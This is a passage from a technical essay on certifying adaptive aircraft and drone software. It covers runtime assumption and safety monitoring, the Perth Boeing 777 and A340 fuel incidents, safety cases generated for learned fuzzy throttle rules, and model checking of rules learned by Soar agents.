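A program therefore tries to prove R from A1, A2, A3 and S′. It can prove the timing part because R2 includes the wait. It can also prove the battery part, because R2 sends the drone to the alternate site only when that site is nearer than base, so 19 minutes are still enough. But it can't prove that the site is clear, and the counterexample is a drone landing where someone has parked a truck. Adding a fourth assumption, A4, that the alternate site is clear, completes the proof.

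The program could do all this in flight, but it cannot make A4 true. A survey of the site supports A4 only until something changes. A camera could check the site on arrival, but if the alternate site is ten minutes away, the drone will have used 14 of its 20 minutes by then. If base is 12 minutes from there, the remaining six minutes are not enough to return, and the monitor will have detected the broken assumption too late for the drone to respond safely.

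The proof also shows that the battery gauge, which required so much work in the ordinary update, matters because the in-flight check of A2 uses it. A false reading could also make R2 choose the wrong site, but if A2 holds, both sites are within reach, so R would still hold.

### Assumptions, anomalies and safety properties

Rushby expected little benefit from monitoring software against its own detailed requirements, because certified software usually meets them even when the aircraft as a whole is in trouble. He proposed three other kinds of monitoring.

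Assumption monitoring checks statements such as A2, and existing tools can generate the monitors from formal descriptions. An alarm is an early warning, and the violation that triggered it may turn out to be harmless. If the link fails with 18 minutes of battery left, A2 is false, but the drone can still get home easily if it will be five minutes from base after its wait. The system might only log the violation, or it might start a recovery.

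Anomaly monitoring compares the system's behaviour with a record of normal behaviour. The method comes from computer security, where a tool can often work out a program's normal behaviour from its code. Using the code this way is less useful in avionics, because the certified code may already contain the fault. Rushby suggested recording behaviour during testing instead, since the tests are thorough and engineers fix the faults they find. That seems reasonable for fixed software, but the drone's tests predate R2, so the monitor could raise an alarm the first time R2 fired, whether the rule was good or bad.

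Responding to an anomaly can also be more dangerous than the anomaly. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 rolled at more than 40 degrees per second during a major upset. The display system treated the roll rate as implausible and triggered a reset, which blanked the displays while the pilots were recovering the aircraft.

Safety monitoring checks properties such as "no turn within four minutes of a link loss". A monitor for this property can block the turn command as well as warn.

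Monitors can enforce only safety properties, because a monitor can justify stepping in only once the execution so far establishes a violation. They cannot enforce liveness properties, such as "the drone eventually lands" or "fuel is eventually pumped", because no wait is long enough to prove these false.

Rushby's solution is to add a deadline. "The fuel pumps activate at least once per hour" is violated as soon as an hour passes without pumping, so it is a safety property and a monitor can check it. Enforcing it is harder, since a monitor can block a command that software has issued, but if a pump is broken, the monitor can only raise an alarm or start a backup.

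### The Boeing 777 near Perth

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up without warning. It rose from about 38,000 to 41,000 feet while its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The displays showed that it was close to flying both too fast and too slowly. The crew returned safely to Perth.

Rushby attributes the upset to a restart procedure in the unit that supplies air and motion data. The procedure was valid only if at most one accelerometer had failed, but two had. Rushby concludes that monitoring this assumption directly would not have been feasible, because systems cannot always detect which of their components are faulty. He cites the incident as a reason for anomaly monitoring.

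According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), one accelerometer had failed in June 2001, giving falsely high readings, and the unit had stopped using it. The maintenance computer had recorded the failure, but the unit's software did not check this record at start-up. When a second accelerometer failed in 2005, a software error let the unit use the first one again. A monitor could have caught the error by comparing the unit's list of working sensors with the maintenance record at each start-up, without having to diagnose anything. But someone would have had to think of that check, and none of the certification tests had included this sequence of failures.

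The aircraft's main flight computer did have one runtime check that helped. It compared the unit's acceleration values with those from a backup and limited the effect of extreme ones. Boeing kept the check even though analysis and testing during development had indicated that such values could not occur. The Bureau found that the check had made the initial pitching less severe. This is good evidence for Rushby's general position, since the check caught something that analysis had ruled out.

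### The Airbus A340 fuel emergency

In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost one engine over the Netherlands, and a second began to lose power about ten minutes later. The aircraft still had more than 25,000 kg of fuel, but the tanks feeding those two engines were empty. Two computers were supposed to move fuel between tanks automatically. Rushby explains that the computer in control could no longer send commands, and that the backup systems did not take over because the two computers had not both reported failure.

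Rushby used this incident to introduce the hourly deadline, which can be tested against the timeline in the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007). Automatic transfers stopped at about 19:34, and the first engine ran down at about 03:30. An hourly monitor would have raised the alarm by about 20:34, almost seven hours before the engine failed.

The same monitor might also raise false alarms on flights without a fault. The centre tank held 5,312 kg when transfers stopped, and the aircraft was burning about 9,500 kg an hour, so normal transfers would have emptied the tank in a little over half an hour. The next transfer the investigators list, from the tail tank, was due only when an inner tank fell below 4,000 kg, which took until 01:28 on this flight. Unless the system moved fuel for some other reason in between, the pumps could properly have stayed idle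 for hours. A better property to monitor is that an inner tank never stays below 17,200 kg while the centre tank still has fuel to transfer, which would have failed at 19:41.

The aircraft's designers had already provided for fuel warnings. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch lists five occasions between 19:41 and 02:58 when the crew should have received one. Stored data indicated that the fuel computers had detected the problem, and the investigators concluded that the warnings were probably not transmitted because the controlling computer had lost its outputs. The warning system disregarded a separate backup low-fuel signal as long as at least one fuel computer appeared to be working. Another monitor would have helped only if it had its own means of alerting the pilots.

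Rushby blamed the failure on faulty requirements and concluded that monitoring the computers' low-level requirements would not have detected it. The investigators also found that an oversight in the installed software version had removed an internal checker's ability to shut off a faulty computer. Monitoring that function might have helped. Similarly, one version of the 777's software had accidentally suppressed the accelerometer error, and a later version exposed it again. Both weaknesses were in software that had already passed the ordinary approval process, so recertification after every change would not be guaranteed to prevent this kind of mistake.

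### Whether this avoids recertification

Rushby presents runtime methods as an addition to the work done before deployment, which already prevents most accidents in foreseen conditions. He treats certification as ultimately a human judgement and, despite the proposal's name, does not suggest that aircraft certify themselves.

The adaptive software Rushby considered was also mostly for emergencies in which the normal controls could no longer cope with damage. An authority might tolerate some doubt about this software because the aircraft could be lost anyway. It would worry far more about a monitor that switched to the adaptive controls by mistake. Rushby therefore wanted to derive such monitors from a formally analysed safety case, so that developers could argue for a high probability that a monitor would never fail. Passenger aircraft with safety-critical functions that adapt continuously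 seemed especially hard to certify. The drone's learned rules are closer to this case, because they apply every time the link fails.

None of these papers follows a learned rule through the whole process or reports that an authority accepted one, but they do suggest what an authority would have to approve. Rushby imagined software that generates new behaviour along with a certificate, which is a proof that a separate program can check. For the drone, the authority could approve the requirement, assumptions A1 to A3, the proof checker and a design that allows any rule with a valid proof.

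Suppose the drone then learned R3, which switches off its survey camera after a link loss to save power. The proof would succeed under the three approved assumptions. Nobody would need to make a new judgement, and the drone would still match its approved design, so it would avoid recertification. R2 would still need recertification, because its proof requires A4, and a person has to decide whether A4 is believable. The runtime check would only help the engineers prepare, by giving them a counterexample and the missing assumption, though that could still save them a good part of the impact analysis.

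Even R3 could cause trouble if the authority had later accepted R2 because the camera would check the alternate site. R3 would remove the support for A4 by switching off the camera, but the checker would still pass R3 because the proof takes A4 as given. To catch this, the developer would have to expand the formal argument to include the reasons for believing each assumption. This is possible for a camera, but much harder for something like the habits of the staff who keep the base clear.

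## A power controller that writes a safety case for each rule it learns

Rushby imagined software that would supply a proof with each new behaviour. A doctoral student at the University of Central Lancashire, with BAE Systems as industrial partner, built something similar but more modest. *The Integration of Explanation-Based Learning and Fuzzy Control* (Timperley, 2015) describes a power management system for drones whose hardware changes between missions. A new battery or engine may need new control rules, and new rules mean more certification work. The system derives the rules itself and drafts part of a safety case for each one.

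Timperley, Mokhtar and Howe set out the reasoning behind it in an earlier workshop paper, *Adaptive Safety Arguments and Explanation-Based Learning* (2013). They argued that an adaptive system should have an adaptive safety argument. If the generated safety cases are still valid after a change and the rest of the certification argument holds, the whole argument should hold too.

### Learning a rule from one example

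Most machine learning looks for patterns across many examples. Explanation-based learning can work from a single example because it starts with knowledge about the subject. Ellman (1987), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, illustrates it with the card game hearts, in which players try not to win tricks that contain hearts. A student watches a teacher who holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts. Another player leads the eight, and the teacher plays the seven. The student knows the rules and can explain that the teacher chose the seven because it is certain to lose the trick and gets rid of a higher card than the four or the two would. This explanation doesn't involve the score or the teacher's other suits, so the student can ignore them and keep the general rule of playing the highest legal card that is certain to lose. Ellman counts Soar's chunking as a form of the same method.

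To do this, a program needs a domain theory, which is a set of facts and general rules usually written by an expert; a goal, which is the conclusion to explain; and a training example, which is a set of observations. The program works backwards from the goal. It finds a rule in the domain theory whose conclusion matches the goal, treats that rule's conditions as new goals, and continues until every branch ends in an observation or a basic fact. If a branch fails, the program goes back to its last choice and tries another rule. The result is an explanation tree, with the goal at the top and the observations and basic facts at the bottom.

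The program then generalises the tree by replacing its specific values with variables and joining the bottom directly to the top, which gives a new rule that skips the steps in between. Timperley also uses the tree before its values are replaced, because a flight controller needs instructions for a particular situation.

### One throttle rule from start to finish

A fuzzy controller applies the rules, using labels such as "small" and "large" as well as exact numbers. Timperley uses seven labels: none, tiny, small, medium, large, huge and full. The system spaces them evenly between the lowest and highest values observed for each input, so the centres of *n* labels are (max − min)/(*n* − 1) apart. For a throttle range of 0 to 1, the centres are one-sixth apart, with "huge" at 0.83 and "full" at 1. A throttle setting of 0.95 is therefore "full" to degree 0.7 and "huge" to degree 0.3. The learning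 program receives only the strongest label, "full", while the controller uses both degrees when it applies a rule.

The domain theory contains one control strategy, which is to lower the throttle by one level when the aircraft is climbing at least as strongly as it needs to. It compares the label for the climb rate with the label for the height still to gain before the next checkpoint. On its 23rd simulated flight, an Airbus A320 had a full throttle, a full climb rate and no height to go. The program derived a rule from this situation as follows:

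1. The goal is to reduce the throttle to some level N, which is still unknown.
2. According to the domain theory, this goal holds if the system intends N and N is lower than the present throttle.
3. The system intends N if the height to go has the same label as the climb rate or a lower one, and N is one level below the present throttle. The first condition holds because "none" is lower than "full".
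4. A basic fact places "huge" directly below "full", so N is "huge".
5. The program collects the three observations from the bottom of the tree and drops the facts about the order of the labels. This leaves the rule "if the throttle is full, the climb rate is full and the height to go is none, set the throttle to huge".

Building these trees takes a lot of computation, so Timperley would build them at a ground station and have the drone only run the finished rules, which takes less.

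### The simulated flights

Timperley tested the system on the all-electric EMG-5 glider and the A320 in the X-Plane flight simulator. Every flight started at Dunedin airport in New Zealand and passed five checkpoints at heights between 600 and 2,000 feet. Each aircraft flew the route 50 times with the learned rules and 50 times without them.

The domain theory could only lower the throttle, so the system needed an autopilot to raise it. The system took throttle commands from the autopilot and the fuzzy controller, each ten times a second. X-Plane's own automatic throttle would have overwritten the fuzzy controller, so Timperley wrote a replacement that set the throttle to 100 per cent to climb and to zero to descend.

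The glider learned 32 rules, 21 of them on its first two flights, and learned no new ones after about 40 flights. On 20 flights with the complete set of rules, it finished with noticeably more charge in its battery than without them. It also climbed more gently and flew somewhat lower, which saves energy by itself. To check whether this explained the result, Timperley ran 50 more flights without learned rules but with lower checkpoints, and concluded that the lower altitude did not account for all of the saving.

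On the A320, the controller learned 41 rules from the same domain theory, only two of which are also in the glider's list. The A320 also used less fuel, though the savings were small compared with the amount it carried. Timperley reports that every flight with a complete set of rules saved fuel, but the controller was still learning new rules on flight 46 of 50, so only the last four flights had a complete set.

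The savings appear in graphs, without percentages. The baseline was a throttle that was nearly always fully open or fully closed, so almost any smoother control might have beaten it. The experiment's main purpose was to show that one general strategy can produce different working rules for two very different aircraft, and it did show this.

On the A320's 23rd flight, the autopilot took a significantly different route and the fuel figure was out of line with those of the other flights. The rule derived above and six others come from that flight, and all 35 rules that the A320 learned from then on apply only when the climb rate is "full". The rules still follow from the domain theory, but a reviewer would want to know whether the anomalous flight had changed which situations the system could recognise.

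### Rules by analogy

Ordinary explanation-based learning stops when the domain theory doesn't cover a new piece of hardware. Timperley added a way to continue by analogy. Suppose the theory has a rule about when a battery can supply a device, and the maker replaces the battery with a fuel cell. The program cannot prove that the fuel cell is a battery, so it compares their definitions. Both require something, give off some waste and produce energy. Based on this overlap, the program substitutes "fuel cell" for "battery" in the rule.

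The same method can go badly wrong. In another of Timperley's examples, an airspeed sensor and an engine also have similar definitions, so a rule for switching off an unused sensor might be applied to the engine. In *Explanation-Based Learning With Analogy for Impasse Resolution*, Timperley, Mokhtar and colleagues (2016) therefore use analogy only when no deduction is possible, since similarity does not prove that a rule for one thing applies to another.

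For the experiment, the domain theory included a strategy for reducing the throttle but none for pitch, the angle of the aircraft's nose. The program had to adapt the throttle strategy, which it did indirectly by changing the height to go that the autopilot received. It derived 25 rules when the controller ran ten times a second, and the glider generally ended its flights with less charge than without them. Timperley then tried four slower rates, and each produced some flights better than the baseline and some worse. Running the controller four times a second generally helped, but efficiency fell significantly in the later flights, and no rate was clearly the best. He describes the controller with analogy as not currently certifiable.

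### Turning the explanation into a safety case

The explanation tree shows why a fuzzy rule exists, which the rule itself does not. Timperley noticed that the tree resembles a safety case in the Goal Structuring Notation, since both break a goal into smaller goals until each branch ends in support. The first step is to redraw the tree in that notation. The tree's goal stays a goal, its reasoning steps become smaller goals or strategies, and its observations become solutions, which is the notation's term for items of evidence.

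So far the diagram shows only why the system derived the rule. The second step uses another domain theory, about safety, which safety engineers would write. The program attaches every matching item from this theory to each node of the tree. Where a node represents reducing the throttle, for example, the program adds the claim that the reduction does not make the aircraft unsafe, along with the support for that claim.

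Timperley published three of these fragments, and one of them is for the A320 rule derived above. The table below sets out its logic.

| Claim | Support in the fragment | What the support amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft had these throttle, climb and height readings | Simulator data | Evidence, but only that the situation occurred |
| "Huge" is one level below "full" | Facts about the order of the labels | True by definition |
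| The aircraft can always still climb | A study of how the autopilot and controller share the throttle | Promise, marked as undeveloped |
| Climb rate and height to go are the right inputs | A statement that they approximate a gradient | Reasoning without data, marked as undeveloped |
| One level down is a suitable reduction | A study of how finely to divide the labels | Promise |
| The labels do not hide important situations | A second study of how finely to divide the labels | Promise |
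| The labels keep the same widths after deployment | Simulation of the flight envelope, the range of conditions the aircraft may fly in | Partly done, on one route |
| Timing does not stop the system from learning a necessary rule | A comparison of timings over the flight envelope | Promise |
| The three readings are reliable | A safety case for each sensor | Three promises |

The safety theory contributes nine solutions to this fragment, and seven refer to work that somebody still has to do. The fragment even includes the question of whether each sensor exists outside the simulator. Timperley fairly calls the fragments skeletal. The program wrote only a list of missing evidence, though such a list is useful to an engineer who has to prepare a full safety case.

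The three fragments are also nearly identical. One is for a glider rule that lowers the throttle from "tiny" to "none", which cuts the power completely. It contains the same claim as the fragment for a small reduction from full power, that the aircraft can always still climb, and relies on the same promised study. Timperley points out that engineers could write more specific entries in the safety theory. But they would have to know in advance which rules deserve special attention.

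### What a static checker could test

Timperley suggests in the thesis that a static checker or a mathematical assessment might show whether a generated safety case is valid, but did not build one. The published rules and fragments are detailed enough to work out what such a check could achieve.

The derivation is the easiest thing to check. A small program could confirm that every step in the tree correctly applies a rule from the domain theory. Steps that rely on two labels being different need care, because the program treats labels as different if it fails to prove them the same. This is harmless with seven labels but would be risky in a theory with missing facts. A valid derivation proves only that the strategy recommends lowering the throttle, whereas Rushby's theorems had a safety requirement as their conclusion.

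A checker could also examine the form of the safety case for loops or unsupported goals. A strict checker would reject the A320 fragment because two of its branches are marked as undeveloped. If someone deleted those markers, the fragment would pass even though the same studies were still missing.

The set of rules is more promising to check. Two simple checks are whether any situation has conflicting instructions and how many of the relevant situations have a rule. Each of the three inputs has seven labels, which gives 343 combinations. The strategy applies only when the climb rate's label is at least as high as the label for height to go, which is true of 28 of the 49 pairs, and the throttle is above "none", which leaves six levels. The theory therefore allows a throttle reduction in 28 × 6 = 168 situations.

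| | Glider | A320 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 32 | 41 |
| Situations with a rule | 32 (19%) | 37 (22%) |
| Situations with conflicting rules | 0 | 3 |

One of the three conflicts involves the rule from flight 23, which sets the throttle to "huge". For the same situation, the A320 learned to set it to "large" on flight 35 and to "medium" on flight 41. If the controller averaged the three rules with equal weight, it would choose "large", a cut of two levels where the strategy calls for one. The likely cause is that the domain theory's rule for finding the next level down accepts any lower level. The 25 rules derived by analogy contain four more conflicts of this kind.

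The safety case fragment for flight 23 cannot reveal the problem because it covers one rule in isolation. A static check of the whole list finds the problem immediately, so such checks are worth having.

The effect of a rule also depends on which other rules the system has learned so far, because a fuzzy controller blends neighbouring rules. The glider has a rule that lowers a "huge" throttle to "large" when the climb rate and the height to go are both "medium", but it has no matching rule for a "full" throttle. Suppose the throttle is at 0.95 and the controller averages the rules that apply, weighted by how strongly each applies. Only the "huge" rule applies, so the throttle drops to 0.67. If the glider had also learned the missing rule, the result would be 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.67, or about 0.78.

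### Rules that pass and are still unsafe

When the glider's climb rate and height to go are both "full", the controller has a rule for each of the six throttle levels. These rules have no conflicts or gaps, and each lowers the throttle by exactly one level, as intended. But the controller acts ten times a second. If nothing raised the throttle again, six steps would take the glider from full power to none in under a second, before its climb rate could respond much and while it still had the greatest height to gain.

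The autopilot prevented this in the experiments by repeatedly opening the throttle. Safety therefore depended on how the two systems shared control, which the first study missing from the fragment would examine. The tests with slower controllers raise some concern about this interaction, because changing the rate made a difference in which Timperley could not find a clear pattern.

The labels can also mislead a checker. The system scales each input to its own range, and Timperley notes that the labels carry no information about where zero lies. Suppose the glider's climb rate has ranged from −1,200 to 1,200 feet per minute and its height to go from −500 to 1,300 feet (these figures are invented). The centre of "small" is then −400 feet per minute for the climb rate and 100 feet for the height to go. One of the glider's rules lowers the throttle from "small" to "tiny" when both inputs are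 "small". With these ranges, the rule would reduce power while the glider was sinking and still needed to climb. A checker that compared only the labels would pass the rule because both inputs have the same label.

To catch this, the checker would need the scale of each input and a safety property in physical units, such as "never reduce power while sinking below the next checkpoint". Someone would have to write that property, as with the four-minute rule for the survey drone.

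### Why learning stays off in flight

Timperley concluded that the system should learn offline and that its learning should be switched off within the certified flight envelope, though it might resume outside the envelope, for example after a failure. Changing the rules requires recertification, which is impossible in flight, and he found no automatic validation method trustworthy enough to justify changes in real time. He did not claim that the generated safety cases could replace approval.

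A new rule would therefore go through a slower process on the ground. The system would generate a safety case for the rule, tools would check the case, and a person would inspect it. Timperley expected manual review to remain necessary. He hoped that engineers could compare the safety cases from before and after a change to find which claims it had affected, which would reduce the work of impact analysis. This is plausible, but the thesis has no measurements of the time needed to generate or review a fragment, and no authority or independent safety engineer assessed one.

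The domain theory also needs its own safety argument, because its mistakes carry over into every rule. The conflicting A320 rules show how much one loose condition can matter. Timperley thought this approach could reduce certification work, since a domain theory might be much smaller than conventional control software and the learning algorithm would not need to be recertified for every application. But he left open how to certify the theory.

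Battery charge rose overall once the glider had learned its rules, but the experiments also did not establish that each new rule was an improvement. Some might have made things worse, alone or in combination with others. Timperley recommended testing the rules individually and together. Testing every combination would quickly become impossible, since even 32 rules have more than four billion subsets.

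### Approving every possible rule in advance

Timperley suggests that future work might certify every rule the domain theory could produce. Rushby's *Safety Cases for Adaptive Systems* similarly proposes proving a controller safe for any numbers it might learn, so that learning could affect only performance.

This looks feasible for the throttle theory, which could produce only 168 different rules if each one lowers the throttle by a single level. With the loose condition, it could produce 588, because a rule could then choose any lower level. A program could check either list almost instantly, and engineers could read all 168 rules in an afternoon. They would also have found the loose condition before the first flight.

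Approving the rules individually would not be enough, because the controller blends them and the system might have learned any subset. There are about 4 × 10⁵⁰ subsets of 168 rules, but engineers could cover them all with a short proof instead of testing each one. If every rule lowers the throttle by one level and the controller takes a weighted average, no subset can lower it by two full levels in a single step. Engineers would need a similar proof for repeated steps, and it would have to include the autopilot.

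The developer would also have to fix the scale of each label, or an approved rule could later change meaning. That would remove some of the flexibility Timperley wanted, because automatic scaling was supposed to let old rules work with new hardware. After a hardware change, engineers would have to set the scales again and repeat any proof that depended on them.

If the authority accepted all this, a newly learned rule from the list would need no recertification. But the developer could then install all 168 rules at the start, and the drone would not need to learn them. It would work much like the autopilot that looks up its gain in a table. Advance approval would be more useful for a theory that could produce millions of rules, too many to install on a small computer. However, engineers could no longer read the whole list and would have to rely on general proofs. Advance approval would not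 cover rules derived by analogy, because the program creates those only when the approved theory provides no answer.

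## Drone and copilot agents whose learned rules are model-checked

Timperley proposed an automatic check on learned rules but did not build one. Researchers at NASA and the Florida Institute of Technology built one for a drone agent written in Soar. Their translator turns the agent's rules, including one it learned, into a model that a program can search exhaustively. In *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation*, Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues applied the translator to the survey drone's emergency, a lost radio link.

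The researchers started from what pilots and controllers do well. They read 29 reports about arrivals at Charlotte airport in North Carolina and found 99 descriptions of people adapting to a disturbance. They sorted these into 19 strategies, such as preparing an alternate plan and the condition that should trigger it. They then wrote several of the strategies into the agent as Soar rules to guide its learning.

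### How Soar turns an impasse into a rule

Soar keeps its picture of the current situation in working memory. For a drone, this might record that the link is down and the ground below is lightly populated. The rules are in long-term memory, and their conditions refer to facts in working memory. Soar repeats a fixed cycle:

1. Input puts the latest sensor readings into working memory.
2. In elaboration, every rule whose conditions hold fires. The results may satisfy the conditions of other rules, so this continues until no more rules can fire.
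3. In the decision phase, Soar selects an operator, which is a possible action such as "start a 2-minute timer".
4. Rules apply the operator by changing working memory.
5. Output sends any resulting commands to the aircraft.

According to *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025), many Soar rules can fire together, but Soar can select only one operator at a time. Rules therefore propose operators and attach preferences to them. A preference can require, prohibit or reject an operator, mark it as acceptable, best or worst, rank it above another, or indicate that the choice does not matter. Soar goes through the preferences in a fixed order. It looks for required operators first, then removes prohibited and rejected ones, then removes any that rank below another candidate, and so on until one is left.

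Soar reaches an impasse when the preferences do not settle the choice. If rules propose a 2-minute timer and a 4-minute timer, both acceptable, and no other preference separates them, they tie. If one rule ranks the 2-minute timer higher and another ranks the 4-minute timer higher, the preferences conflict. Two required operators, or one that is both required and prohibited, cause a constraint failure. A no-change impasse occurs when Soar has no operator to select or no rule that can carry out the selected one.

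Soar tries to break the impasse in a substate, a temporary workspace where other rules might compare the risks of the two timers and rate the 2-minute timer as better. Soar then selects that timer, and chunking builds the new rule. Its conditions are the facts from the original state that led to the rating, and its action is to give the same rating. The next time those conditions hold, the rule fires during elaboration and there is no tie.

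The reasoning in the substate affects the aircraft before the new rule exists. A checker that held back each new rule until the rule passed would therefore protect the drone during later lost links, but not during the first, when it learned the rule. To cover the first as well, the drone would have to follow an approved default until the check finished.

### The lost-link drone

Neogi and colleagues based the drone's procedures on existing manuals and interviews with drone pilots.

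| Link | Ground below | Response | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Any | Carry on | None |
| Lost | Populous to lightly populous | Return to base when the timer ends | 1 minute |
| Lost | Lightly populous | Return to base when the timer ends | 8 minutes |
| Lost | Unpopulated | Descend and hold course to try to regain the link | 1 minute |

If the link comes back before the timer ends, the drone continues its mission. A longer timer therefore saves more missions but increases the risk of flying over a town without a link. For safety, the drone may spend no more than one minute over a populated area without a link.

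Two of the procedures overlap. When the link fails over lightly populated ground, one calls for a 1-minute timer and the other for an 8-minute timer. Neogi and colleagues used this overlap to let the agent learn. Over a series of flight trials, the agent compared timers of different lengths, added timers of 2 and 4 minutes, and learned to prefer the 2-minute timer to the 4-minute one.

The learned preference ranks a 2-minute timer above a 4-minute timer when both are acceptable. It has no condition about the link or the ground, so it applies wherever other rules propose both timers, but it cannot start a timer by itself. Chunking can produce more powerful rules. For example, the agent in *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* uses chunking to learn how to carry out the action that a new verb describes.

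Neogi and colleagues say the agent also learned to create the extra timers, but the rule they print for the 4-minute timer is identical to the preference rule. The rule they print for starting a 2-minute timer contains an explanatory comment, which suggests that a programmer wrote it. The preference rule is therefore the study's only clear example of a rule that no engineer wrote.

They trace the preference to the drone's uncertain forecast of where populated ground begins. A shorter timer makes the drone check the ground below more often, so an error in the forecast does less harm. This is sensible for people on the ground, but air traffic controllers might object, because the learned rule brings the turn forward from four minutes to two and controllers need the full four. The agent could not take this into account because nobody had given it a requirement about air traffic.

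### From Soar rules to timed automata

The researchers chose the model checker Uppaal partly because it handles time. Its models consist of timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks that the transitions can test and reset.

*Formal Assurance for Cooperative Intelligent Autonomous Agents* (Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues, 2018) describes how each Soar rule becomes an automaton with two states, Start and Run. The rule's conditions become a guard on the transition from Start to Run, and its actions become updates to variables. For the learned preference, the guard would be that both timers are acceptable, and the update would rank the 2-minute timer higher. A separate scheduler automaton broadcasts a signal that makes enabled rules fire. It then checks whether the agent has reached its goal, and broadcasts again if not.

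Soar's working memory is a branching structure of objects and their attributes, while the Uppaal model uses a flat list of variables. The translator joins all the names along each branch into a single variable name. This works when the structure is fixed, but Soar rules can also build new structures as they run. An earlier poster from the group, *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, lists outstanding difficulties that include pointers and values that rules fill in at runtime. The 2018 translator also did not support arithmetic and handled only two kinds of preference.

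Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested it on a copilot agent with 15 rules for an engine failure during take-off. Uppaal stopped with an error because a counter could grow without limit. The developers had added the counter to keep Soar from reaching an impasse while it waited for new data. Simulated flights had not revealed the fault because something always happened before the counter grew too large.

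The translation algorithm is supposed to guarantee that the automaton can do everything the Soar rule can do. *Assuring Intelligent Systems* (Carvalho, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2021) gives a proof of correctness for the translation and presents the method as independent of how the agent learns. That independence is plausible because the translator needs only the finished rule.

A guarantee of this form suits safety properties, because if the automata cannot break a property, neither can the Soar rules. The automata might also do things that Soar never would, which could cause false alarms but would not hide a violation. The guarantee gives less support to a claim that something can happen, because the only example might be one of these extra behaviours. It also covers only the translation from rules to automata, so the population database, the model of the drone's flight and the Soar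 software that runs the rules all need their own evidence.

### The six requirements and the missing one

Neogi and colleagues checked six requirements, which amount to the following:

1. After losing its link, the agent runs a timer until the link returns.
2. After a loss over populated or lightly populated ground, it starts the procedure with the 1-minute timer.
3. After a loss over lightly populated ground, it starts the procedure with the 8-minute timer.
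4. If the agent has taken control and the population value is null, it starts the procedure for unpopulated ground.
5. If the agent has taken control and needs to turn round urgently, for example because a 1-minute timer has expired over a populated area, it commands the drone to reverse its path.
6. Learned rules resolve ties between operators.

All six passed, but they do not include the limit of one minute over a populated area, even though Neogi and colleagues describe it as the constraint on what the agent may learn.

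The fifth requirement comes closest, but it concerns a command rather than the time spent over people. Suppose the drone's forecast misses a large town, and the drone crosses into the town just as its timer starts. When the timer ends, the drone instantly reverses and flies back along the same path at the same speed.

| Timer | Time flying into the town | Total time over the town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
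| 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |

The learned preference halves the exposure, from eight minutes to four, but still breaks the limit. Even the 1-minute timer breaks it if the return flight counts toward the exposure. To comply, the drone would have to turn back within 30 seconds of entering the town.

Uppaal could check the limit directly. The modeller would add a clock *x* that restarts whenever the drone enters a populated area without a link, or loses its link over one, and ask for a proof of:

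A[] (link lost and area populated) imply *x* ≤ 60 seconds

A[] means "in every state the model can reach". Someone would also have to add the drone's speed, its turning time and the possible layouts of populated ground to the model, because the Soar rules do not contain this information.

The proofs of the second and third requirements also may not establish which timer runs first. Both requirements apply over lightly populated ground but call for different timers, and the agent might be able to satisfy both by starting one procedure and later the other.

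The sixth requirement, the only one about learning, is that a tie occurs and that the agent resolves ties by selecting the best learned solution. The requirement as worded would still hold if the agent had learned the opposite preference, for the 4-minute timer over the 2-minute one, because that would also resolve the tie. The check therefore establishes that the learning mechanism works, but not whether the learned preference is safe.

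### Whether the check is fast enough for flight

Neogi and colleagues ran the check on a MacBook Pro with a 2.8 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory, not in flight. They checked each part of the sixth requirement 100 times.

| Property | Average | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|
| A tie occurs | 1.21 s | 1.33 s |
| Learned rules resolve ties | 20.85 s | 23.97 s |

Together, the two parts take about 22 seconds on average, or 37 per cent of the drone's 1-minute timer. The drone could therefore start the approved 1-minute timer when its link fails, check the new rule while the timer runs, and switch to a longer timer only if the rule passes. But a flight computer running at a third of the laptop's speed would need about 76 seconds in the worst case, longer than the 1-minute timer. These times also leave out the other five requirements and the missing limit.

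The check is far too slow for decisions an aircraft makes continuously. The take-off agent received new flight data every 200 milliseconds, so about 104 updates would arrive during an average run of the slower check. A flight controller that runs 50 times a second would complete about 1,000 cycles in that time. The check could examine a rule about where to land, but not a change that must take effect at the next elevator movement.

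Neogi and colleagues say their results demonstrate scalability, but they give no times for larger sets of rules. Every Soar rule becomes its own automaton, so the model grows each time the agent learns a rule. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had already planned to look at merging rules because the number of automata was becoming fairly large.

The growth in checking time would depend on what the new rules contain. The preference for the 2-minute timer refers only to timers already in the model, so it may add little checking time. A rule that depends on a new yes-or-no fact, such as whether it is raining, can double the number of states, and ten of these facts could multiply it by 1,024. The number of possible preferences also grows faster than the number of timers, since four timers form six pairs and ten form 45.

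The number of rules an agent can learn before the slower check takes more than a minute depends on how checking time grows. For illustration, it would be 40 rules if each added one second, but only 12 if each added 10 per cent. Checking time also depends on the property being checked. On the same agent, the second part of the sixth requirement took 17 times as long as the first.

Checking only the newest rule would be faster but could miss conflicts like those among the A320's throttle rules. For example, if the drone's agent later learned to prefer the 4-minute timer in high winds, it would reach a conflict impasse on a windy day. The agent also records its decisions to turn back for other drones to learn from, so a fleet might need a separate check for each drone's set of rules.

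### The Collins Aerospace copilot

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, worked with Florida Tech on a copilot agent for air taxis. In simulations, the agent assists the pilot of an AW609, an aircraft whose rotors tilt so it can take off vertically. It warns the pilot if a position sensor becomes unreliable, for example when tall buildings interfere with GPS, and suggests other landing sites if something blocks the landing pad. The pilot makes the final decisions.

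*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* divides the verification into two stages. It first models the pilot and the agent as components with contracts, much like those in a modular safety case. The pilot's contract includes responding to warnings. The paper proves that if both components meet their contracts, the pair has the required safety properties, including that the aircraft does not switch sensors if the pilot rejects the warning.

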